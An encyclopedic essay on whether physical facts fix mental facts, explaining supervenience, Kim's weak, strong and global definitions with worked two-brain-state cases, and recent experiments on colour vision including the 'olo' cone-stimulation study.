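# Whether Physical Facts Fix Mental Facts: Supervenience and Materialism about the Mind

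## Do the physical facts settle the mental facts?

The mind-body problem is the question of how thoughts, feelings and sensations relate to the brain, the body and the rest of the physical world. Materialists, also called physicalists, answer that the physical facts fix all the facts, including the mental ones. For people, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this means that thinking, feeling, speaking and reasoning are physical abilities that depend on the makeup of a person's brain, body and surroundings. Dualists answer that the mind, or part of it, is something beyond the physical. Much of the modern argument between them uses the technical word supervenience. Mental properties supervene on physical ones when there cannot be a mental difference without a physical difference. The American philosopher Donald Davidson brought the word into the philosophy of mind in 1970,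 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005).

A woman who has eaten nothing since the morning sees a ripe tomato on her kitchen counter. Light bounces off the tomato into her eyes, cells in her retinas respond, and activity spreads through the visual parts of her brain. Signals from her empty gut also reach her brain. Meanwhile, the tomato looks red to her, she feels hungry, she thinks that there is a tomato on the counter, and she wants to eat it.

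A complete physical description of the scene would give the position, mass and charge of every particle in her body and in the kitchen, the state of every field, and the basic laws of physics. If the surroundings turn out to matter, the description could cover the whole universe and its whole history. The words "red", "hungry" and "tomato" would not appear in it. Nobody could write such a description, but we can still ask whether her mental life could have been different if all of these physical facts had been the same.

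The physical facts about a scene settle most of its other features. Once the position of every particle in a tomato is fixed, so is the tomato's shape, even if the description of the particles never mentions roundness. The philosopher David Chalmers makes the same point about life in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Any world physically identical to ours contains a physically identical kangaroo, and that kangaroo is alive. Chalmers thinks conscious experience is the exception, while materialists think the physical facts settle it too.

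### What a perfect copy would share

A property is a way a thing can be, such as being round. A fact here is a thing having a property, such as this tomato being round, or several things standing in a relation, such as the tomato lying on the counter.

A thing's intrinsic properties are those it has whatever goes on around it, such as the tomato's mass and shape. Its relational, or extrinsic, properties depend on other things, such as belonging to the woman or lying a metre from the sink. The American philosopher David Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), tied this distinction to duplicates. If a machine copied the tomato down to the arrangement of its electrons and quarks, the copy would be in a different place and might have a different owner. Intrinsic properties are the ones that never differ between duplicates.

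Lewis saw that it is circular to define intrinsic properties as those that duplicates always share, since duplicates are just things that share all their intrinsic properties. He avoided the circle by starting with a small class of "perfectly natural" properties, which make things really alike and which physicists try to list. Two things are duplicates if they have exactly the same perfectly natural properties. The argument about the mind depends on the notion of a physical duplicate, which is a thing or a world exactly like another in every physical respect.

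A physical duplicate need not share all of the original's properties. In Chalmers's example, an exact replica of the Mona Lisa is worth less than the original because Leonardo did not paint it. Some descriptions of the woman's mind also depend on more than her physical makeup. A physical duplicate of her in an empty room would not see a tomato, because there would be none to see, but it might well seem to see one and feel just as hungry. Chalmers takes hallucination and illusion as evidence that experience depends directly on what happens inside a creature, and on its surroundings only through their effects on the inside. Thoughts are a harder case, because what a thought is about may depend on what the thinker has encountered. Lewis avoided this difficulty by comparing whole worlds instead of individual people, since a duplicate of the entire world has the same tomato and the same history.

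Feeling hungry and thinking about a tomato differ in another way that matters throughout the subject. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, says there is something it is like to see a vivid green or to feel a sharp pain. Phenomenal properties concern what such experiences are like, such as how red looks or how hunger feels. Intentionality is a different feature, being about something. The woman's belief is about the tomato, and it would be false if the thing on the counter were made of wax.

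Hatfield's *The new science* describes the history of the word "intentional". Aristotelian philosophers of the thirteenth to seventeenth centuries held that the form of a colour travels through the air to the eye. To explain why the form of red does not turn the air red on the way, they said that in the air it has only "intentional being", meaning that it points to the colour in the object without being a full instance of it. Modern philosophers no longer appeal to travelling forms, but they still use "intentional" to describe pointing to something.

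Most arguments against materialism concern phenomenal properties. We can fairly easily see how a physical system could pick out a tomato, report it and reach for it, even if neuroscientists need a century to work out the details. Chalmers calls explaining such abilities the "easy problems". His hard problem is explaining why any feeling accompanies this activity.

### Possible worlds and two kinds of necessity

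The claim that the woman's mental life could not have been different, given the physics, is a claim about possibility. Philosophers usually spell out such claims with possible worlds. A possible world is a way the universe might have been, complete in every detail. A truth is necessary if it holds in every possible world, and possible if it holds in at least one. Bricker observes in *Concrete Possible Worlds* that philosophers mostly agree that this talk is useful but disagree about how to interpret it. Lewis took it literally and believed that the other worlds exist just as ours does. The arguments about the mind do not depend on whether he was right, and a reader can treat the worlds as complete, consistent stories.

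Metaphysical necessity is truth in every possible world, including worlds with other laws of nature. Nomological necessity (from the Greek *nomos*, law) is truth in every possible world that has our laws. Chalmers compares a cubic mile of gold with a cubic mile of uranium-235. Both seem metaphysically possible, but only the gold could exist under our laws, because that much uranium would not be stable. A male vixen is metaphysically impossible, since no world contains one, whatever its laws.

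His other example comes closer to the shape of the dispute about the mind. For one mole of an ideal gas, pressure *p*, volume *V* and temperature *T* obey

*pV* = *KT*,

where *K* is a constant, about 8.3 joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin in a volume of 25 litres the pressure comes to about 100 kilopascals, roughly that of the atmosphere. Under our laws there is no way to have that amount of gas at that temperature in that volume with some other pressure. So pressure supervenes on temperature and volume, for a mole of gas. But in a world where *K* is twice as large, the same temperature and volume go with 200 kilopascals. The "cannot" in "there cannot be a difference in pressure without a difference in temperature or volume" has only the strength of a law.

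Sydney Shoemaker and others oppose this way of drawing the line. They hold that a property such as charge would not be the same property if it obeyed different laws. If they are right, fewer laws could have been different than the gas example suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assumes the opposite for at least some properties, but acknowledges that this is controversial.

Whether a truth is necessary, meaning that it holds in every possible world, is a separate question from how people know it. People know a truth a priori when reasoning alone suffices to justify it, as with "every vixen is female", and a posteriori when justifying it takes experience. Many philosophers long expected the necessary truths to be the a priori ones, but Saul Kripke's lectures of the early 1970s persuaded most of them that some necessary truths can be known only by experience. "Water is H₂O" became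 the standard example. Chemists had to discover it, but if it is true, no possible world contains water that is anything else. If the rivers of some possible world contain a different clear, drinkable liquid, that liquid is not water.

So one can ask whether the physical facts in the kitchen guarantee that the woman is hungry, and separately whether a perfect reasoner could deduce her hunger from those facts. Some materialists answer yes to both questions. Others think her hunger is like water, in that the physical facts guarantee it although nobody could derive it from them by reasoning alone.

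### What dualists and materialists think is in the kitchen

Substance dualists think that the physical description leaves out one of the things present, the woman's mind. René Descartes gave the classic argument for this view in the *Sixth Meditation* (1641). He reasons that he has a clear idea of himself as a thinking thing without extension in space, and a clear idea of body as an extended thing that does not think. God could create whatever Descartes clearly understands, so God could create either one without the other. Things that can exist apart are distinct, so his mind is distinct from his body and can exist without it.

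Property dualists think the description covers every thing there is to describe, since the woman is entirely physical, but leaves out some of her properties, above all how red looks to her and how her hunger feels. They hold that these properties are not physical and that her physical properties do not fix them with metaphysical necessity. Lewis, himself a materialist, put their complaint well when he said that physics may cover every thing there is and still leave out some of the ways in which physical things differ.

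Reductive materialists think a complete physical description of a creature leaves out nothing about its mind, because mental states are physical states. On the most familiar version of this view, hunger is a certain brain state. Non-reductive materialists agree that nothing is left out, but they doubt that hunger is identical to any one physical property, since an octopus with a very different nervous system may be hungry too. They still hold that hunger is nothing over and above the physical processes in whichever creature has it. The phrase "nothing over and above" has proved hard to spell out, and materialists disagree about how to do it.

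### The dots and the picture

One set of facts can fix another even when the two sound nothing alike. The usual model is a picture made of dots, which Lewis described in 1986 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) uses to introduce the idea. Such a picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, yet "all there is to the picture is dots and non-dots", each at its point in the grid. No two pictures could differ in symmetry or clutter without differing somewhere in their dots.

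A three-by-three grid makes this exact. Each point either has a dot or lacks one, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible pictures. Exactly 64 of these are symmetrical from left to right, because the right-hand column has to match the left and only six points remain free (2⁶ = 64). Being symmetrical is just being one of those 64 arrangements, so placing the dots settles whether the picture is symmetrical. The dependence runs in one direction only, because adding a dot to the middle column of a symmetrical picture changes the dots but leaves the picture symmetrical.

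Materialists think mental features are patterns in the world's physical features, as a picture is a pattern in the spots that make it up. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis gives the example of a picture made from a grid of a million spots. He insists that the picture really exists and has its overall properties, but holds that an inventory listing only the spots would be complete. He thinks the mind is related in the same way to the arrangement of atoms, or of whatever replaces atoms in the true physics.

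The model illustrates what materialists claim but gives no evidence that the claim is true. It also makes the mental case look easier than it is, because anyone who can see the dots and knows what "symmetrical" means can work out whether the picture is symmetrical. Nobody can yet work out the feel of hunger from facts about neurons. Lewis replies that people also had to discover that boiling is a certain process among molecules, and it would be absurd to conclude from this that boiling is an extra ingredient of the world. Dualists accept the point about boiling but deny that hunger is like it.

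### What dualists grant

Dualists can accept that laws link brain and mind, so that an identical brain would not feel hungry on Monday and full on Tuesday. Descartes saw no conflict between dualism and such laws. He writes that he is not lodged in his body as a sailor is in a ship, and that hunger is a "confused" way of thinking that arises from the close union of mind and body. The connection puzzled him. In a modern paraphrase of his *Sixth Meditation*, he can find no link that he understands between a tugging in the stomach and the decision to eat, "except to say that nature taught me so". But on Hatfield's account, he took the relation between a brain state and the red that someone experiences to be arbitrary but lawful, set up by God or nature.

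The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that just about everyone, "even a Cartesian dualist", accepts some version of the supervenience of the mental on the physical. For a Cartesian, that version may be limited. The lawful relation that Hatfield describes covers sensations, appetites and emotions, but Descartes also thought that the mind could do pure geometry, such as reasoning about a thousand-sided figure, by turning in on itself without help from the body. A strict Cartesian would therefore grant that the woman's hunger and the look of the tomato go with the state of her brain, but might not grant this for every thought she has.

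Present-day property dualists concede more. Chalmers thinks it very likely that, in the natural world, any two physically identical creatures have exactly similar experiences, and denies only that this had to be so. He explains the difference with an image from Kripke, in which God has created all the physical facts. If materialism is true, God's work is done, because those facts guarantee the woman's hunger. If Chalmers is right, God must still ensure that a law connects physical states with experiences.

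When a dualist says that the mental supervenes on the physical as a matter of natural law, the natural laws include the psychophysical laws, which link brain states to experiences and are not part of physics. On this view, the physical facts and the laws of physics do not by themselves fix the mental facts, so there is a possible world with the same particles, moving in the same ways under the same physical laws, in which the woman's double reaches for the tomato and feels nothing (philosophers call such a double a zombie). Materialists deny that there is any such world.

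A materialist and a dualist like Chalmers expect the same experimental results. If two people could be in exactly the same physical state and surroundings, both philosophers would predict that these people have the same experiences of hunger and of red. Closer correlations between brain activity and experience therefore support a claim the philosophers share, and could refute the view that experience varies independently of the brain. The materialist and the dualist disagree about whether the "cannot" in "there cannot be a mental difference without a physical difference" expresses metaphysical necessity or only natural law. The correlations do not settle this, because every brain that anyone examines is in a world with our laws.

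## Definitions of supervenience

Philosophers have made the slogan "There cannot be a mental difference without a physical difference" precise in several ways that do not all agree. Some definitions compare two people in the same world, some compare two people in different worlds, and some compare two whole worlds. Each definition can cover all possible worlds or only those with our laws.

By convention, A is the set of properties that supervene and B is the base set. As a toy example, let B contain just two brain states, b1 and b2, and A just two experiences, seeing red and seeing green. "Seeing red" here means having an experience of red, whatever is in front of the person's eyes.

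### Comparing individuals

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim drew the main distinction in papers from 1984 and 1987. B(*x*, *w*) is the set of B-properties that an individual *x* has in a world *w*, and A(*x*, *w*) is the set of A-properties that *x* has there.

A **weakly** supervenes on B if, for every world *w* and all *x* and *y* in *w*:

if B(*x*, *w*) = B(*y*, *w*), then A(*x*, *w*) = A(*y*, *w*).

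A **strongly** supervenes on B if, for all worlds *w* and *v*, every *x* in *w* and every *y* in *v*:

if B(*x*, *w*) = B(*y*, *v*), then A(*x*, *w*) = A(*y*, *v*).

Under weak supervenience, two people in the same world who have the same brain state never see different colours. Under strong supervenience, this holds even when the two people are in different worlds. The strong form entails the weak one because it also covers two people in the same world.

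The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* illustrates the difference between weak and strong supervenience with a replicating machine. If engineers on Earth make an exact physical copy of someone, weak supervenience guarantees that the copy has the same mental characteristics. If people in another possible world build a copy from the same blueprint, only strong supervenience guarantees this. Moyer (2008), in *Weak and Global Supervenience Are Strong*, describes the difference with functions. Strong supervenience requires a single function from base properties to mental properties in all worlds, while weak supervenience allows a different function in each world.

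Some properties supervene weakly but not strongly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people in one world have asserted exactly the same things. Either both have asserted something true or neither has, since the facts are the same for both. Somebody in another world, where the facts are different, might assert the same things and be wrong every time. So having asserted a truth supervenes weakly, but not strongly, on what a person has asserted.

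That case is easy to explain, but the mental case is much harder. Davidson said that he meant only weak supervenience when he applied the idea to mental properties, and the moral philosopher R. M. Hare said the same about values. Suppose someone in b1 sees red in one world and someone in b1 sees green in another. Weak supervenience still implies that no single world contains both people. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn called this the "ban on mixed worlds" and argued that it needs explaining. Anyone who holds only the weak view also needs an explanation that doesn't prove strong supervenience.

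### The versions with "necessarily"

Kim also wrote both definitions in the notation of modal logic, where □ means "necessarily", ∀ "every", ∃ "some", ∧ "and", and → "if … then". The weak form is

□∀*x*∀*F*∈A[*Fx* → ∃*G*∈B(*Gx* ∧ ∀*y*(*Gy* → *Fy*))]

and the strong form is

□∀*x*∀*F*∈A[*Fx* → ∃*G*∈B(*Gx* ∧ □∀*y*(*Gy* → *Fy*))].

Weak supervenience means that, necessarily, anything that has an A-property *F* also has some B-property *G* such that everything with *G* has *F*. Strong supervenience also requires that, necessarily, everything with *G* has *F*. If seeing red supervenes on brain states, a woman who sees red must be in some brain state, perhaps b1. The weak form requires only that everyone in b1 in her own world sees red, while the strong form requires this in every possible world.

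Kim at first took these formulas to be equivalent to the definitions that compare individuals, but Brian McLaughlin pointed out in 1995 that the formulas require more. Suppose A contains only the property of being a mother, and B contains being female and being a parent. Two people cannot differ in whether they are mothers without differing in at least one property in B, so the comparison definitions hold. But the formulas require a single property in B that makes whoever has it a mother, and neither property does this, since some females have no children and some parents are fathers. By the comparison definitions, being hungry also supervenes on not being hungry, because two people who differ in one differ in the other, but not being hungry doesn't make anyone hungry.

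The two styles of definition agree if the base is *closed*, meaning that any property built from base properties with "not", "and" and "or" is also in the base. Suppose that A strongly supervenes on B in the comparison sense, and that someone sees red. Joining every base property she has and the negation of every base property she lacks with "and" gives a single conjunction, which may be infinite. If B is closed, this conjunction is in B. Anyone in any world who satisfies it has exactly the same base properties as she has, and so sees red. The conjunction is therefore the *G* that the strong formula needs. The same reasoning inside one world yields the weak formula.

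The converse derivation does not require closure. Suppose two people share all their base properties and one of them sees red. By the formula, she has a base property that guarantees seeing red. The other person has that property too, and so also sees red.

*In Defense of Global Supervenience* (Paull and Sider 1992) credits Kim with a further result that depends on "or". If we take the long conjunctions for everyone, in every world, who sees red, and join them with "or", we get one enormous base property that people have, in every possible world, exactly when they see red. In the toy version this property might be as simple as "b1 and not b2", but in reality nobody could write it down. Even so, it is a problem for materialists who think that mental properties are irreducible, because it means that each mental property has a physical condition that necessarily matches it.

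Whether they can escape by rejecting closure depends on what properties are. If a property is whatever a predicate can express, then "not", "and" and "or" plainly yield new properties. If properties are universals, real features that different things share, there may be no negative or disjunctive ones, as the philosopher David Armstrong argued. Closure also clashes with how people sort properties into families. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we do not say cats have a geological property just because they are not igneous, sedimentary or metamorphic. It would be just as strange to say that Descartes attributed a physical property to minds when he denied that they take up space.

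Closure makes no difference to the comparison definitions because, as Paull and Sider show in an appendix, two things that have the same properties from a set also share every property built from that set with "not" and "and". The dispute over closure matters only for the claim that each mental property has a base property that guarantees it.

The two styles of definition also differ on things with no base properties. Two ghosts with no physical properties are trivially alike physically, so the comparison definitions require them to be mentally alike but allow them to have minds. The formulas rule out minds for these ghosts, because they require anything with a mental property to have a base property as well. Closing the base under "not" removes this difference by giving the ghosts the property of being in neither b1 nor b2, though a materialist should hesitate to call that a physical property.

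Bertrand Russell observed that no number of particular facts entails a general fact. A list of people who see red, however long, does not entail that everyone sees red, because the list might be incomplete. But two worlds that differ in whether everyone sees red must also differ in some particular fact about who exists or what they see. General facts therefore supervene on particular facts even though particular facts do not entail them. If a base is to include properties that guarantee the general ones, it must also be closed under "every" and "some".

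### Logical features

Supervenience is reflexive because any set of properties A supervenes on itself, since there cannot be an A-difference without an A-difference. It is also normally transitive, so if the mental supervenes on the biological and the biological on the physical, then the mental supervenes on the physical.

Supervenience is neither symmetric nor asymmetric. The surface area and the volume of perfect spheres supervene on each other, because each fixes the radius. In other cases, supervenience holds in only one direction. A washing machine and a paper bag differ physically but not mentally, since neither has any mental properties, so the physical does not supervene on the mental even if the mental supervenes on the physical. Supervenience requires only that properties vary together, so it can hold where neither family of properties depends on the other.

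Supervenience and entailment are different relations, and neither guarantees the other, though they are easy to confuse because both are reflexive, transitive, and neither symmetric nor asymmetric. One property entails another if, necessarily, whatever has the first has the second. Being a brother entails being a sibling, but being a sibling does not supervene on being a brother. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Sarah has a sister and Jack is an only child, so they differ in whether they are siblings even though neither is a brother.

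Cases of supervenience without entailment are just as easy to find. The mother example is one, with a base that is not closed. Such cases also arise whenever "cannot" means only that the laws of nature rule something out. For example, the temperature and volume of the mole of gas fix its pressure under our laws but do not entail it.

### Comparing whole worlds

Perfect copies can differ in relational properties, such as being painted by Leonardo, which is a reason to compare whole worlds instead of individuals. Roughly, A is usually said to *globally* supervene on B if any two worlds with the same pattern of B-properties have the same pattern of A-properties.

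The phrase "the same pattern" causes trouble because whether two patterns are the same depends on how we pair the objects in the two worlds. *What Is Global Supervenience?* (Leuenberger 2009) shows this with two tiny worlds, one containing a red cube and a blue sphere, and the other a blue cube and a red sphere. If we pair the objects by shape, the worlds match in shape but differ in colour, and pairing them by colour does the reverse.

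Philosophers therefore define global supervenience through mappings. A mapping between two worlds pairs each inhabitant of one with exactly one inhabitant of the other and leaves nobody over, so it exists only if the worlds have equally many inhabitants. Two worlds with two inhabitants each have two mappings between them, and two worlds with three each have six. A mapping is B-preserving if partners always have exactly the same B-properties. (If B contains relations, partners must also stand in the same relations.)

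Three forms of global supervenience are in use:

- **Weak global:** whenever there is a B-preserving mapping between two worlds, there is also an A-preserving mapping between them.
- **Intermediate global:** whenever there is a B-preserving mapping between two worlds, at least one mapping between them preserves both B and A.
- **Strong global:** every B-preserving mapping between any two worlds is also A-preserving.

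In these definitions, "any two worlds" includes a world paired with itself. The strong form entails the intermediate form, which entails the weak form. Strong individual supervenience entails all three, because it rules out any two individuals with the same B-properties and different A-properties, and a B-preserving mapping that failed to preserve A would pair two such individuals.

For a single property, weak global supervenience fixes only how many things have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an invented property, being "griffic." If being griffic supervenes on the physical only in the weak global sense, and the griffic things in our world are the Eiffel Tower and the Queen Mother, then in a physical duplicate of our world they could be a tea towel and the Grand Canyon.

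Oron Shagrir and Karen Bennett introduced the intermediate form to link the two patterns more tightly, but Leuenberger discovered that, surprisingly, it is not transitive. Suppose for simplicity that every world contains exactly one tallest giraffe and exactly one smartest animal. Everything is identical to itself, so every mapping preserves self-identity. Between worlds of equal size, some mapping also pairs one world's tallest giraffe with the other's. Being the tallest giraffe therefore supervenes, in the intermediate sense, on being self-identical, which in turn supervenes trivially on being the smartest animal. But being the tallest giraffe does not supervene on being the smartest animal, because the tallest giraffe may be the smartest animal in one world but not in another of the same size, and then no mapping between them preserves both properties.

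### Three cases with two brain states

Small cases show how the five forms differ. Count only people as inhabitants.

Case 1 has two worlds with the same number of people, all in brain state b1. Everyone in the first world sees red, and everyone in the second sees green. Within each world, people in the same brain state have the same experience, so weak individual supervenience holds. Strong individual supervenience fails because people in b1 see red in one world and green in the other. Every mapping between the worlds preserves brain states but none preserves experiences, so all three global forms fail.

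Case 2 has a single world with two people, both in brain state b1, one of whom sees red and the other green. Both individual forms of supervenience therefore fail. The global forms depend on mappings of the world onto itself. Mapping each person to themselves preserves everything, so the weak and intermediate global forms hold. Swapping the two people preserves brain states but pairs someone who sees red with someone who sees green, so strong global supervenience fails.

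Case 3 again has two worlds, each with one person in b1 and one in b2. In the first world the person in b1 sees red and the person in b2 sees green, and in the second world the experiences are swapped. Weak individual supervenience holds because no two people in the same world share a brain state. Strong individual supervenience fails because b1 occurs with red in one world and green in the other. Only one mapping between the worlds preserves brain states, and it pairs people who see red with people who see green. A different mapping preserves experiences. Weak global supervenience holds because both kinds of mapping exist, but the intermediate and strong global forms fail because no mapping preserves both brain states and experiences.

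| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak individual | holds | fails | holds |
| Strong individual | fails | fails | fails |
| Weak global | fails | holds | holds |
| Intermediate global | fails | holds | fails |
| Strong global | fails | fails | fails |

Supervenience is a claim about all worlds in the relevant range, but each case tests only the worlds it describes. "Fails" is final because a single counterexample refutes the claim. "Holds" means only that these worlds contain no counterexample, though others might. Sider (1999), in *Global Supervenience and Identity across Times and Worlds*, gives the same warning about an example with the structure of case 3, which he credits to Phillip Bricker. The example proves that the definitions differ in logical form, but leaves open whether any real properties satisfy one and violate the other.

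### Does global supervenience entail strong individual supervenience?

The strong individual and strong global forms both fail in all three cases, so the cases don't show whether one ever holds without the other. Philosophers argued over that question using the rough notion of "the same pattern" before they had distinguished the forms of global supervenience.

In 1984 Kim offered a proof that global supervenience is equivalent to strong individual supervenience. Bradford Petrie replied in 1987 with a counterexample involving two worlds of two individuals each. In a version about brains, both people in the first world are in brain state b1, but only one of them sees red. In the second world only one person is in b1, and neither sees red. Strong individual supervenience fails because someone in b1 sees red in the first world and someone in b1 does not in the second. Global supervenience is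 not violated, because the two worlds have different patterns of brain states. Petrie concluded that the two forms are not equivalent, and Kim conceded the point. Kim added that the first world alone violates weak individual supervenience, so global supervenience does not entail even that.

Paull and Sider objected that Petrie's two worlds are consistent with global supervenience but do not show that it holds. Nor could he stipulate that there are no other worlds, because the set of possible worlds could not have been different. Someone arguing about ethics, by contrast, can suppose that there are only two people, because that could have been true.

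They also gave a reason to expect global supervenience to fail once the worlds Petrie left out are included. Their principle of isolation is that, for any object in any world, some world contains only a duplicate of that object. If brain states and colour experiences are intrinsic, then one world contains only a duplicate of Petrie's person in b1 who sees red, and another contains only a duplicate of the person in b1 who does not. These worlds have the same pattern of brain states but different patterns of seeing red, so global supervenience fails on this reading of the example.

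Kim and Petrie were nevertheless right that global and strong individual supervenience differ, and Paull and Sider gave a better example. Let the base contain being red and being blue. Call a thing *M* if it is red and something in its world is blue. Any mapping between any two worlds that preserves red and blue also preserves *M*, because *M* is defined from them, so *M* globally supervenes on the base. Now compare a red ball that shares its world with a blue ball to a red ball that is alone in its world. The two red balls share all their base properties, but only the first is *M*, so strong individual supervenience fails.

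*M* is an extrinsic property and the base contains only intrinsic ones. J. C. Klagge objected that the two red balls differ in a relational property, since only the first exists alongside something else. They do, but that property is not in the base, which contains only being red and being blue. Kim concluded that the forms fail to be equivalent only when the supervening set contains extrinsic properties and the base excludes them. Robert Stalnaker later proved half of this. If the base is closed under "not", "and", "or", identity and quantification, strong global supervenience entails strong individual supervenience. Closure adds properties such as "being red in a world that contains something blue" to the base, so the two red balls are no longer alike.

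The mappings also settle Kim's remark about weak individual supervenience. Moyer takes any two individuals in one world that have the same base properties and swaps them, leaving everything else in place. If the base contains no relations, this mapping preserves the base properties, so under strong global supervenience it must also preserve the A-properties, and the two individuals must have the same ones. For such a base, strong global supervenience therefore does entail weak individual supervenience. Petrie's first world is in effect case 2, and it violates strong global supervenience by itself.

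Kim also objected that global supervenience is too loose to make the mind depend on the body. It allows a world that differs from ours only in the position of one hydrogen atom in deep space to contain no minds at all, because the two worlds are not exactly alike physically. Paull and Sider replied that strong individual supervenience has the same problem. By itself, it does not exclude a near-duplicate of George Bush who differs from him by one displaced atom in the brain and has no mind, because no definition that concerns only exact likeness can exclude such cases.

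Their positive reply is a dilemma. If global supervenience is true, then either the mindless world is impossible, or minds really do depend on that atom, which would be bizarre but still a dependence on something physical. They think the mindless world is impossible. This seems right as far as it goes, but we consider a distant atom irrelevant because we have a rough idea of how minds depend on brains, and supervenience alone does not supply that idea.

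### When the forms coincide

If both sets contain only intrinsic properties, most of these distinctions disappear. Moyer argues for this with a principle of recombination, which says that for any two individuals in any worlds, some world contains a duplicate of each. In case 1, the principle implies that some world contains a person in b1 who sees red and another person in b1 who sees green, so weak individual supervenience fails too. It fails in case 3 for the same reason.

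Bennett used the isolation principle to reach a similar result for the global forms. If duplicates of the two people in case 2 each have a world of their own, some mapping between the two worlds preserves brain states but none preserves experiences, so even weak global supervenience fails. The same is true of the two people in b1 in case 3. If seeing red and being in b1 are both intrinsic, adding these worlds changes every "holds" in the table to "fails". Recombination also undermines the view that weak individual supervenience holds for such properties without the strong form, since it supplies the mixed worlds that Blackburn's ban was meant to exclude.

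The proofs have some weaknesses. Moyer objects that Bennett counts two individuals as alike in B only if their parts also match. Two people with the same system of neurons would then not count as alike if one had more parts, which is not what people usually mean by strong individual supervenience. Moyer's own proof of the equivalence for global supervenience, which swaps two duplicates in a single world, avoids this problem, at least when the base contains no relations. Recombination is also open to doubt. If a particle's charge necessarily brings a surrounding electric field, two things might be unable to share a world. Moyer responds by defining "intrinsic" to require independence from other things, but he acknowledges that this leaves open whether the properties we care about are intrinsic in that sense.

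His result also applies to some extrinsic properties. Being within a metre of a negative charge depends only on the region around the individual, and recombination can copy that whole region. The result does not extend to being the tallest person in the world, which depends on there being nobody taller anywhere. If Bob is the tallest in one world and Sue is the tallest in another, and they differ in height, no world can contain duplicates of both in which each is the tallest. Being the tallest supervenes weakly on height, because people of equal height in one world are either all the tallest or all not, but it does not supervene strongly.

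Philosophers disagree about which form of supervenience to use. Shagrir (2013), in *Concepts of Supervenience Revisited*, concludes that strong global supervenience is the most advantageous notion. Leuenberger finds it too strict. Suppose a mapping of our world onto itself swaps the numbers seven and nine and leaves everything else alone. If numbers exist and have no physical properties, this mapping preserves everything physical, yet it sends a prime number to one that isn't prime. By this standard, being prime fails to supervene on the physical, even though the same numbers are prime in every world. One repair he considers is to allow only mappings that also preserve set membership and the relation of part to whole.

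Moyer would drop the weak and global forms. In his view, any global claim about the mental and the physical amounts to a strong individual claim whose base includes a person's physical relations to other things, and stating the individual claim directly is clearer. Much of his disagreement with Shagrir is about convenience, because their preferred forms rule out the same worlds once the base includes those relations.

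## What seeing colour, feeling hunger and having thoughts depend on

How much of the physical world fixes a mental state depends on the kind of state. The woman in the kitchen sees red, feels hungry and thinks there is a tomato on the counter, and these states need not vary with the same physical facts. Scientists have changed how a patch of light looks by choosing which cells in the eye absorb it, and have changed how much mice and people eat by acting on neurons and hormones. For thoughts, most of the evidence comes from imagined cases.

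### Colour

Daylight vision begins with the cones, light-sensitive cells in the retina. L cones respond best to long wavelengths, M cones to medium ones and S cones to short ones, but each type responds to a broad stretch of the spectrum, so one cone's response isn't enough to identify the colour of a light. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an M cone absorbs 10 in every 100 photons of a certain green light and 1 in every 100 of a certain red light. It responds identically to 100 green photons and 1,000 red ones, because it absorbs 10 either way. An L cone beside it absorbs 8 in 100 of the green and 4 in 100 of the red, so it absorbs 8 photons from the green light and 40 from the red. Comparing the two cones' responses distinguishes lights that the M cone's response alone cannot.

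Neurons further along the pathway make this comparison, as *Spatial summation of individual cones in human color vision* explains. Some respond to the difference between L and M signals, and others to the difference between S signals and the other two combined. Physiologists call this opponent coding. The code may be more complex in the visual cortex. *Asymmetries in hue percepts and early cortical color coding* compares the cortical code for hue to the one for the tilt of lines, where cells differ widely in the angle they respond to most strongly.

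The ranges of the three cone types overlap so much that any ordinary light that excites M cones also excites L cones, S cones or both. In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (2025), Fong, Doyle and colleagues tried to make M cones respond alone. They mapped the types of 1,000 to 2,000 cones in a patch of each subject's retina. Then, while the subject stared at a fixed point, an infrared scanner tracked the eye's movements and a visible laser delivered about 100,000 tiny doses of light a second, each aimed at a single cone. The subject saw a square 0.9 degrees wide, slightly narrower than a little finger at arm's length, four degrees to one side of the fixed point. The researchers named the colour of pure M stimulation "olo".

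Five subjects made 222 colour matches, each time turning dials to adjust a colour until it looked the same as a laser-made colour that alternated with it in the same spot. Some matches used light of nearly a single wavelength, which produces the most saturated colours (the least diluted with white) that people ordinarily see. All the subjects in this comparison had to add white to the laser-made colour olo before it matched one of these lights, somewhere between 501 and 512 nanometres. Undiluted olo was therefore more saturated than any ordinary light of that hue. Subjects called it "teal" or "green, a little blue", and rated its saturation 4 out of 4, against an average of 2.9 for the single-wavelength lights.

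The control condition matters most for the question of dependence. The researchers randomly mixed in trials with the same laser doses, but with each dose landing two cones away from its target. Subjects then saw the laser's ordinary colour. In another test, subjects had to report the tilt of a red line on an olo background, or which way a red dot was rotating. They did well when the laser was aimed correctly and could only guess when it was off target. The laser's wavelength was the same in both conditions, so how the square looked varied with which cells absorbed the light.

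No subject saw pure olo. Fong and colleagues estimate that the target cone captured only a third of the light that cones absorbed, and its neighbours captured the rest. In a subject whose cones are 32 per cent M, an attempt at pure olo would therefore put about 2.6 times as much light into each M cone as into each L cone, whereas perfect aim would put none into the L cones. Three of the five subjects were also coauthors, though they did not know which condition they were seeing, and the other two worked in one of the participating laboratories. A colour match is also a judgement of sameness, so it is good evidence that two squares look alike to one person, but it doesn't show how either looks to anyone else.

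Colour experience does not supervene on the present state of the cones either. Fong and colleagues write that if a device holds the activity of every cone steady, the colour fades to nothing in under ten seconds. The same momentary cone activity can therefore occur both when a person sees a colour and when they see none. The supervenience base has to include later stages of the visual system, or at least what the cones were doing a few seconds earlier.

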